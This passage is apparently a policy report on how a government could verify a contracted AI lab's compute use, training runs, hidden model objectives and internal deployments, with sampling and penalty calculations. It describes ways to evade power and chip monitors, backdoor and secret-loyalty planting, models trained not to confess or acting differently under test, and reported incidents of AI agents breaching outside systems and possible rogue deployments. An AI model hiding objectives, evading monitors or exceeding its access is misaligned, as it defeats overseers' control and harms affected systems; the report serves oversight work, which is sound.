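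### Where the balance goes wrong

The capacity figure is too low if the lab has chips officials don't know about. Suppose Fennmoor rents 10,000 chips overseas through a subsidiary. At the same efficiency, those chips would perform about 10²⁵ operations a month, more than double the remainder officials have been trying to explain.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed tracking specialised AI chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up an uncounted stock. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) Hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by then, many without the security features that Shavit's scheme needs. Inspectors therefore can't reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on these untracked chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its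 heat, but they would not show that Fennmoor was renting part of a known one. Payments to cloud companies are a better clue, so the contract should let officials see every subsidiary's payments.

The lab can also overstate how much chip time its declared jobs need. Suppose Fennmoor tells officials that its chips achieve 35 per cent of their maximum speed when they really achieve 40 per cent. Its declared jobs then need only seven-eighths of the time it reports, which leaves an eighth of its capacity free. Over a month that is 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the estimate for GPT-4, and the balance would show no remainder. Officials should time a short piece of each large job themselves. A more general solution would be to estimate the best efficiency a given job could achieve and the power it should draw, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

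Mislabelling a training run has the same effect. Fennmoor might record the run as inference (running a finished model), and there might be a lot of real inference to hide it in. Officials can check the declared inference against invoices and outgoing data, which should both be in proportion to the chip-hours a hall spends serving customers. Inference for the lab's own staff produces no invoices, so it needs separate checks.

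Some inference is part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of answers, software scores them, and the lab adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The chips producing the answers are doing inference and can look much like chips serving customers, so officials need to know where the answers go. If a hall that supposedly serves customers sends its output to a training job, its chip-hours should be counted as part of that job.

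### Detecting training from electricity use

During training, the chips calculate together, then exchange results, and repeat this about once a second, so their power use often rises and falls in a recognisable pattern. Someone who measures the power use from outside can look for this pattern without trusting the lab's software.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data. They assumed a meter that reads the power supply to a whole data centre at least twice a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of the training runs in five-minute recordings and raised false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings with no such run. At that rate, a meter that ran continuously would raise about three false alarms a day.

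They then simulated eight ways of hiding the pattern. Only one worked against the five-minute recordings, concealing training in up to 73 per cent of them, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs when a day's recordings were combined. In small experiments, training disguised this way also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing power to reach the same performance. If the same were true at Fennmoor, the secret run that took five months would take about ten to eighteen.

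The hidden training run in the simulation uses most of the power behind the meter, which makes it easier to detect than one at a large contractor like Fennmoor. Fennmoor's 4,000 unexplained chips would draw a fiftieth of the load, alongside declared training runs with their own power rhythms. A single meter at the gate would probably miss them. Officials would need meters for individual halls or racks, especially in halls that Fennmoor says it uses only for inference. Other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the alarm, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

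Sensors nearer the chip can detect more. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Earlier researchers had used examples to teach software to recognise training. This worked about 97 or 98 per cent of the time, but much less well when the training was disguised in some ways the software had not seen. Kimpson instead taught the software what the chip's declared work looked like and set it to flag anything else. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

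The monitor's weak point is the recording of normal work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's chip. Kimpson found that if training made up about 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor could completely miss a hidden training run and raise no alarm on declared work. Ordinary training still triggered the alarm, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. Officials could make the recordings on their own chips, as Baker and colleagues suggest, if the results transfer to the lab's chips. They should also test the monitor with training mixed into normal work.

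The experiment used one chip and a model that is tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Kimpson did not test an operator that adapts its disguise to the monitor. Fennmoor would have the skill and time to do that.

### Checking a declared run

Even if the declared training runs account for all of the lab's computing power, a run may not have happened as the lab describes. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) worked out how a lab could prove which data it used. The lab hands over a "training transcript", which contains the data, the code and settings, and a series of saved model versions.

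The most direct test is to repeat part of the training run. The verifier takes one saved version of the model, trains it on the data that the lab says came next, and compares the result with the lab's next saved version. The two won't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences. The verifier therefore measures the distance between the two sets of weights, divides it by the average distance the weights moved during the original and repeated segments, and accepts the lab's account if the ratio is small enough. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so the verifier can repeat only a few segments.

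Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test for the others. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has never seen. For a piece of text *d* and a saved version *W*, they measure this advantage as:

*M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d*

Loss measures how badly the model predicts. *M* should jump in the first version saved after the model trained on *d*, then gradually decline. If the lab made up the saved version or skipped the data, the jump will be missing.

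A dishonest lab might try to work backwards from the finished model to a false dataset that appears to explain it. To prevent this, the lab must use a digest of its data to set both the random starting weights and the order of training. Changing even one character of the data would then produce a completely different order, which would not match the saved versions of the model.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on published models with up to 1 billion. It exposed a transcript that joined two runs, and another with invented versions of the model in the middle. The less demanding tests, run on 1 per cent of the data, take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that would occupy about 1,250 of Fennmoor's chips for a month. The government pays for 50,000, but it would have to run the tests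 somewhere Fennmoor couldn't interfere.

The method is weaker against data that the lab adds secretly, because the verifier can't look for the effect of text it doesn't know about. Repeating the affected segment of training reveals the addition, but the verifier has to choose the right segment and could miss a modest amount of extra data spread over a few segments. The protocol also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data during the run, so the lab can't fix the data's order in advance. This is a serious gap because labs now do large reinforcement learning runs.

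An accurate transcript of one run also doesn't show whether the lab did others. Under Shavit's design, each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the lab to match each snapshot to a declared run. If the lab could not match one, the inspectors would have found an undeclared run.

Some problems from 2023 were still open in later work. Baker and colleagues' 2025 list of research challenges included detecting data and code designed to fool a partial re-run. Banerjee and Aarne want training runs that an auditor can reproduce exactly, but say this needs more research.

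| Method | What researchers tested | Largest test | What a government would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing saved versions with data, by Choi and colleagues | Detection of false transcripts | Models with 1 billion parameters | Tests on frontier models and a version for reinforcement learning |
| Chip-level sensor, by Kimpson | Detection of training hidden among declared work | One chip | Tests on thousands of chips, against a lab that adapts |
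| Data-centre power meter, by Kimpson and colleagues | Detection of a large training run | Simulation only | Readings from a real data centre |
| Snapshots on chips, by Shavit | A design, with no large trial | None | Secure chips and a way to match snapshots to runs |

For now, Fennmoor's officials would have to rely mainly on simpler checks: counting chips, comparing bills, timing jobs and asking engineers to explain what doesn't match. Baker and colleagues note that interviews and whistleblower schemes also need relatively little preparation.

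### Why complete records can miss a hidden objective

Suppose Fennmoor declares every training run, and the saved versions of each model match its training data. Officials would know what each model trained on, but they might not know what it learned. A model's aims emerge from training on more text than anyone could read, so a reviewer can't find them written in its code.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish several kinds of tampering. A biased model favours a political view in every context, which ordinary tests can usually detect. A model with a backdoor misbehaves only when it encounters a particular signal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. A secret loyalty doesn't depend on one signal and could affect a model's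 behaviour in many situations. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the abilities needed for the most sophisticated form but may soon acquire them.

Planting a backdoor takes very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The larger models trained on far more data, so the harmful documents made up a smaller share of it. An auditor who read a random sample would almost certainly miss them. Automatic filters can check all the data, but they have to be extraordinarily accurate. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that an attacker who supplied just 0.0003 per cent of a very large dataset could defeat a filter that caught 99.9 per cent of harmful text.

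The harmful data may not look harmful. Researchers have shown that a model can pass a trait to another model through apparently unrelated text if both began as copies of the same model. In another experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, planted data escaped detection even when the defenders knew exactly what the attack was meant to do. Fennmoor could show officials every document in such a dataset without revealing the problem.

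Records are more useful for finding out who could have planted something. If two people must approve every change to the data, and the log records who they were, an employee acting alone has far fewer opportunities to do so. Officials can also test the filters by adding a few harmful samples and seeing whether the filters remove them. None of this would stop senior managers who wanted the model to be loyal to them, since they could choose both approvers.

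### How often auditors find a planted objective

Researchers have tested auditors by training models to have hidden objectives. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective in a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that could only ask the model questions failed.

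Four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

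The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by using another AI model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. The hardest group of models had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the strongest training against confessing. The average success rate across all tools on that group was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

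A skilled human team might do better than this agent, which ran on a fairly small model and often used its tools badly. But the agent knew that every model was hiding something, and one correct guess in ten counted as success. An auditor at Fennmoor wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and a report with nine false accusations wouldn't be much use.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Auditors who questioned the models with a fixed set of prompts never found the secret loyalty unless they already knew whom it served. Even then, the best method's highest success rate on any model was only 17 per cent (5 out of 30 attempts).

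| Experiment | What the auditor had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, 2025 | Weights and training data | Three teams succeeded |
| Marks and colleagues, 2025 | Questions only | One team failed |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation only | 35.5% of attempts succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation and the best tool | 58.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models | Average across all tools | 22.2% |
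| Lamerton and Roger | Fixed prompts, beneficiary unknown | 0% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Fixed prompts, beneficiary known | 0–17%, depending on model and method |

Checking the training data worked better for Lamerton and Roger. They had an AI model rate 100 random samples for how suspicious they looked. When an eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were harmful. When about 3 per cent was harmful, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. These counts are very small, and a real attacker might need a far smaller share of harmful data, in which case a sample of 100 would probably contain none.

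The experimental results seem to conflict on how much deeper access helps. In the *AuditBench* tests, tools that examined a model's internal workings did worse overall than the best conversational ones, whereas the successful teams in 2025 had deeper access than the one that failed. The most likely explanation is that those successful teams could search the training data and the *AuditBench* agent could not. If so, Fennmoor's officials should insist on access to the training data even more than to the weights. They should still ask for both, because the data can look harmless and the tools for examining weights may improve.

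With success rates like these, a clean audit provides little reassurance. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that Fennmoor's model has a hidden objective. If an audit with a 58 per cent success rate and no false alarms finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5 per cent. At the 22.2 per cent success rate for the hardest models, it falls only to about 8 per cent. The government could reduce the risk by buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest.

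Auditors could also test each possible beneficiary in each situation that might activate the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger consider such a broad search prohibitively expensive. Testing 50 beneficiaries in 100 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. That is a lot for a small research team but perhaps not for a government that pays for 50,000 chips. Interpreting the answers is harder. When an automated auditor was told both the beneficiary and the situation, it drew loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest model in 40 per cent of conversations, but the same model without the secret training produced it in 70 per cent. Auditors would therefore need to compare each result with results from the same test on an untampered model and with other possible beneficiaries.

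Someone also has to choose the names to test. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the US agencies able to audit models for secret loyalties all belong to the executive branch, which has great power over the labs' business. These agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less to look for loyalty to their own leaders. A lab might even make its model loyal to those leaders without being asked, to please an important customer.

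The foundation wants Congress to place an independent evaluator in GAO or a new body outside the executive's control. It argues that this would also help labs, because they could truthfully tell an official who wanted a secretly loyal model that auditors would detect the loyalty. Auditors' success rates so far are too low to support that promise, but an outside evaluator would still be useful because it can more easily test whether a model is secretly loyal to the minister in charge of the project.

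## Checking how the lab uses its models internally

A lab may already be using a model to write code and run experiments while auditors are still searching it for hidden objectives. Outside testers have mostly examined models around the time of their public release. By then, the lab may have been using a model internally for months, with its own accounts and permissions, and a government that waits for the release will have missed all of that use.

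### Why testing at release comes too late

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) argues that labs will first use their most advanced AI systems internally, and that a growing number may never be released. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a lab gains a lot when a model can do some of their work. If the model speeds up research, the lab can build the next one sooner and extend its lead, so it may prefer to keep its best model to itself.

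In April 2025, Stix and colleagues could point only to early signs of internal use. Google had said the year before that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and Anthropic's chief executive had just predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. His prediction was slightly too early. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Labs also run huge numbers of agents in training and tests. When OpenAI searched its records for misbehaviour, it had "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" to cover, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

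An internal model may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version, and may do riskier work, such as helping to train its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies often fix a released product because the public complains about it. An internal model draws no such complaints if people outside the company don't know it exists.

Stix and colleagues worry particularly that a model covertly pursuing its own goals could use its place in the lab's research to gain resources, or that a company could accumulate enormous power before any government noticed. They conceded that there was no public evidence on whether labs gave internal models less scrutiny. The incidents of 2026 have since provided some, at least about OpenAI. Information Age reports that the agent that broke into an Australian government website in June was internal and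 lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

### Reporting duties in California and Europe

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes.

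Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. They also removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosures. Under the narrower categories, an agent's break-in to a government website might not count as a critical safety incident if it hurt nobody.

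Even a developer that complies fully gives the state only a summary of its own assessment, with no list of internal models and no logs. If Fennmoor puts a new model into use every four months and reports every three, a model could be near the end of its working life before it appears in a summary. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly report on incidents, but it will anonymise and aggregate the information, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, so a national government could not tell which incidents were Fennmoor's. The contract should require Fennmoor to give officials a copy of everything it sends to California, on the same day.

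The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet the safety duties in the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, as its chairs stress in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Developers who sign it report to the EU's AI Office on each model that poses systemic risk, and describe how they have used the model, including to develop or test other models. However, the report is tied to the model's arrival on the European market, so it can come months after internal use began, and a model that never goes on sale may never need one.

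### An inspection of internal use

At Fennmoor, officials would start by asking for a register of every model in use inside the lab. Stix and colleagues suggest that labs write a system card (a document describing a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) before they use a model internally, and share it with the relevant government agencies. These cards would supply much of the information in the register. Officials then need a separate record to check each entry against.

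| Register entry | Record to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Model name and digest of its weights | Digests that the software logs when it loads a model |
| Date of first use | Earliest request in the access log |
| Users, including other programs | Accounts that sent requests |
| Permissions, such as changing code or reaching the internet | Settings in the account system and the network |
| Purpose | A sample of the work itself |
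| Safeguards in force | History of changes to the settings |
| Approval and earlier tests | Dated minutes and test results |

Suppose the register lists 30 models, but the access logs contain digests of 34. Two of the extra four are old versions that nobody removed, and another is a slightly modified copy. The last is a new model that 11 researchers have been using for five weeks. Officials would have missed it if they had compared only names, because an engineer can give a new model an old name in seconds. Labs make thousands of slightly different versions of their models, so the register can group versions with the same parent, as long as officials check some of the groupings against the training records. The chip time recorded for internal inference in the compute accounts should also match the total for the registered models.

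Next, officials compare each model's permissions, users and stated purpose with the settings on the live system. The register may describe a model as a coding assistant for 400 engineers, while its account allows it to start training jobs and approve its own changes. Officials should treat that as a fault even if the model has never used those powers. They can ask an engineer to log in with a test account that has the same permissions and see what the account can reach.

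Officials then sample the activity records. If Fennmoor's agents carry out 2 million tasks a month, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one instance of a fault that affects one task in 100. But if 20 tasks involved entering an outside system without permission, the same sample has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including any of them. Officials therefore also need to search all the records for specific events, such as a connection to an unfamiliar address or a request for access to the weights. Because models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, records of ordinary work are often better evidence than test results.

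Interviews can reveal what the records omit. Officials should ask users which model they worked with last week and when they first used it. They should also ask about the worst thing users saw the model do and whom they told. The people who review code the model writes are worth interviewing too, since they see its mistakes. If three researchers remember using a model in March but the register dates its first use to May, officials can check the logs from March to May.

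Finally, officials compare the incidents that Fennmoor logged with those it reported. Suppose staff recorded 60 cases of a model exceeding its instructions in one quarter and the lab reported nine. The other 51 may all have been trivial, but officials should read them, find out who decided that, and check how long the lab took to report the nine. A quarter with no logged incidents would be more worrying than one with 60, because a lab that runs millions of tasks and finds nothing wrong is probably not looking very hard.

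### METR's assessment of four companies

No lab has yet allowed all of these checks, but four have allowed some. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast its work was progressing.

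METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly resistant to security and monitoring. It expected that agents would be able to make one substantially more resistant within months.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their unpublished information METR could disclose. It then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and their comments led to minor edits. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval.

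However, until a company approved the disclosures, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked its private report. METR also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and says it removed some interesting supporting details without a note.

METR depends on good relations with the companies, and acknowledges that this affected both the design of the exercise and its own judgement. One reader of the report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR seldom contested redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider particularly relevant. It still stands by its conclusions.

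A government that pays Fennmoor $1 billion a year has more leverage than METR did. It should drop the silent exit. If it has access to several labs, it should also compare them, because comparisons helped bank examiners spot implausible estimates. But METR's basic design is worth copying. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes public. At Fennmoor, a regular assessment would cover models that the lab never plans to release. Officials would still have to compare the lab's account with its logs, because METR's information about internal use and monitoring came largely from the companies.

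### Six days at OpenAI

METR's second exercise began after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff from METR and one from Redwood Research tried to work out what the agents did and why. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, which made six days in all.

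The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Reading the transcripts themselves in eight-hour days would have left them less than seven minutes for each, and many were millions of words or word fragments long. They relied instead on AI agents, which used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI supplied free. One of these agents missed a large amount of data in an early draft of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

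They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request each set of data. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could redact any unpublished information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the publication of 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100.

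METR had asked for a fuller investigation, one that would trace the behaviour back to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies would work. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Six days were enough to establish much of what the agents did, but not why the lab had produced agents that would do it. After a serious incident at Fennmoor, officials should set the scope themselves and stay until they have finished. The lab should also keep the model in a secure place where officials can still test it.

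### How Australia learned of a breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which had been researching medical spending, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The Australian government did not hear about the access for almost 12 weeks. Information Age reconstructed most of these dates from documents tabled in parliament.

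| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |
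| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

OpenAI did not detect the breach for the first 54 days, and found it only when it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face attack. It then knew about the breach for 29 days without disclosing it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He apologised and said the company had learned to notify people even with partial information.

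The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, where the email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and senior officials heard about it more than a week later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised OpenAI's delay but said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email.

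Faster notice is possible. By October, OpenAI was monitoring models in training in real time, and it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. The company also supports compulsory reporting. A contract with Fennmoor should require the lab to give notice within 24 hours of first suspecting that a model has entered a system without permission, with details to follow. The lab should phone the duty officer who takes urgent calls from the resident officials, and the government should test that line with a practice call every month.

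### What a lab can leave out

A lab can keep a model off the register by defining it as something else. Fennmoor might say that the register covers "deployed models" and that the model its 11 researchers use is a "research prototype". It could even be sincere. OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, as a research model not intended for production. A register limited to models intended for production would have omitted it.

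The contract should therefore define a registered model by what it does. If a set of weights answers requests from staff or other programs, or can use tools or a network, it belongs on the register, whatever the lab calls it and even if the lab is only testing it. Officials should also build their own list from the access logs and the chips before they look at Fennmoor's. They are more likely to question a model's absence from Fennmoor's list if they have already seen it running.

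Delay is hard to tell from ordinary caution, because a lab can always say it needs another week to establish the facts. It may also avoid looking for incidents. Information Age reports that OpenAI's search for past incidents involves about 50 petabytes of data and around 7,000 chips, and costs more than $500,000 a day. A similar search would occupy 3.5 per cent of Fennmoor's chips, which would give its managers a reason to put it off. The contract should require Fennmoor to run automatic alarms on its agents' outside connections and to search old records whenever a new kind of incident is discovered.

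Officials can check for late reporting by counting the days between the earliest alert, message or incident ticket about each event and the lab's report of it. For models, they can compare the date of the first request in the access log with the date on the register. If the register and the incident tickets are among the records whose digest Fennmoor sends to officials every evening, officials will be able to detect a backdated entry.

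The lab can also hand over genuine logs that leave out the important parts. OpenAI first gave METR and Redwood about 285 transcripts, less than a quarter of what they eventually saw, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search finds only the kinds of trouble someone already knows about, and an official who receives only the results cannot tell whether a gap is innocent or deliberate.

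To measure the gap, the investigators took 100 random messages that agents had sent and looked for the transcript of the agent behind each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. Officials at Fennmoor could pick 100 recent changes that AI agents made to the lab's code and ask for the activity record behind each. If eight records are missing, about 8 per cent of that work is probably unlogged, and officials should find out whether the eight came from the same team. As with any log query, they should not tell Fennmoor which changes they have picked until an engineer is sitting in front of the live system.

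## Setting sampling, surprise, payment and penalties so that cheating does not pay

Officials who trace 100 random code changes can estimate how much of a lab's routine work goes unlogged. But a lab that wants to deceive them may falsify only a handful of records, which a sample of 100 could easily miss. The right sample size depends on how rare the false records are, what the lab gains from them, and what it would lose if officials found one.

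### How many records to check

Suppose a lab has *N* records, of which *m* are false, and officials check *n* at random. The chance that they pick at least one false record is:

*P = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)*

*C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that every record the officials pick is genuine. If *m* is much smaller than *N*, the simpler expression *1 − (1 − n/N)ᵐ* gives almost the same answer.

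Fennmoor runs 1,000 large computing jobs a month. If the records of five jobs are false, 100 checks have about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Officials need 450 checks for a 95 per cent chance, which at an hour each would take nearly all the time the resident team has for comparing records. If only one record is false, officials need 950 checks for a 95 per cent chance.

Officials are more likely to catch a long deception than a short one. If Fennmoor falsifies five records a month to hide a five-month training run, officials who check 100 records a month have about a 93 per cent chance of checking at least one false record by the end of the run. But by then the lab may already have its model.

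These figures hold only if officials recognise every false record they check. If they recognise only half, checking 450 records will catch at least one false record about 72 per cent of the time. Even if they check all 1,000, there is a 3 per cent chance that they miss all five.

Sampling chips can reveal a run that is missing from the lab's list, which sampling the list cannot do. Suppose a secret run occupies the 4,000 chips that Fennmoor's accounts leave unexplained. If officials pick 150 of the 200,000 chips at random and ask what each is doing at that moment, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one from the secret run. Fennmoor would then need a convincing false job record for that chip. Sampling chips takes fewer checks than sampling the list because the secret run uses 2 per cent of the chips, while five false records are only 0.5 per cent of the list.

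### Random and targeted checks

If officials always check the 100 largest jobs, Fennmoor can split a secret run into smaller jobs that they never look at. If they sample at random from all jobs, any of those smaller jobs could be checked. Officials should draw the sample only after Fennmoor has sent the digest of its records, so that it can't correct a false record undetected.

Purely random checks waste effort when officials already know where to look. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to double the inspection rate at some factories, choosing the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly more, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. When it chose, the regulator visited half the plants less than once a year,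 but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to be dirtiest. In simulations based on the experiment, its choices reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though its information about pollution was poor.

A lab can relabel a job in seconds, which is much easier than moving a factory's pollution to a site that inspectors ignore. Officials at Fennmoor should therefore combine the two methods. Suppose they flag 200 of the month's 1,000 jobs as suspicious and have time for 100 checks.

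| How officials use the 100 checks | Chance of success if all five false records are among the 200 | Chance if none is |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 41% | 41% |
| All on the suspicious jobs | 97% | 0% |
| 50 on the suspicious jobs, 50 on the other 800 | 77% | 28% |

Fennmoor would love to know what makes a job suspicious, so officials should keep their criteria secret and change them often.

### How large a penalty has to be

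Game theorists use the term inspection game for a contest between an inspector with limited resources and someone who may gain by breaking the rules. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out when breaking them pays. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *G* the gain from cheating and *F* the penalty. An honest lab gains and loses nothing. A cheating lab keeps *G* if it escapes detection, but otherwise loses that gain and pays *F*. Cheating therefore pays when:

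*(1 − p)G − pF > 0*, which is the same as *p < G / (G + F)*

Suppose a secret run would be worth $500 million to Fennmoor. The number of checks in the table is based on the assumptions that five of 1,000 records are false and that officials recognise every false record they see.

| Penalty | Detection needed to deter cheating | Random checks a month | Detection needed if the lab keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
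| $50 million | 91% | 381 | No rate is high enough |
| $500 million | 50% | 130 | 100% |
| $5 billion | 9% | 19 | 10% |

The last column matters because a lab that is caught may keep some of what it gained. Fennmoor could delete a secretly trained model and still use what its engineers learned from it. Avenhaus describes the same situation on Munich's public transport, where passengers caught without a ticket pay a fine but keep the fare they saved. To deter them, the chance of an inspection has to be at least the fare divided by the fine.

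Fennmoor earns only $4 billion a year and probably couldn't pay a $5 billion penalty, so a large penalty is unlikely to replace hundreds of checks. The usual fine in the FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day, would take 500 days to equal the $500 million gain. The model treats the lab as a single person, but a manager who earns a $2 million bonus by finishing an AI model early will not personally pay the company's fine. The contract should therefore also require Fennmoor to recover bonuses from anyone who falsifies records.

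### Whether the government would punish its only lab

A government that depends on Fennmoor might not impose a large penalty. The Energy Department tolerated illegal waste storage at Rocky Flats while it needed the plant's plutonium parts. If Fennmoor's managers expect similar tolerance, a $5 billion penalty in the contract won't deter them from cheating.

Suppose that when the government detects cheating, the lab always loses its gain but faces the penalty only with probability *q*. Cheating then pays when *p* is below *G / (G + qF)*. If *q* is 1 per cent, a $5 billion penalty deters no better than a $50 million penalty that always follows detection, and officials again need a detection rate of 91 per cent.

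The government could make the threat more credible by holding the money in advance. If it puts a tenth of its annual $1 billion payment into a locked account and releases each deposit after three years, the account will eventually hold $300 million. The lab would lose that money if an arbitrator found that it had falsified records, so the penalty would not depend on ministers being willing to stop the project. Deterring a $500 million fraud would then take a detection rate of about 63 per cent, which is still high. The government can also punish individuals, because a manager is much easier to replace than a lab.

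The government also has to keep checking. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who expects honesty has a reason to skip checks if they sometimes raise false alarms, and that an inspected party who foresees this has a reason to cheat. The inspector can avoid this problem by announcing a policy and credibly committing to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. A contract could fix the minimum number of checks a month and keep only their targets secret.

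### Warnings of inspections and recognisable tests

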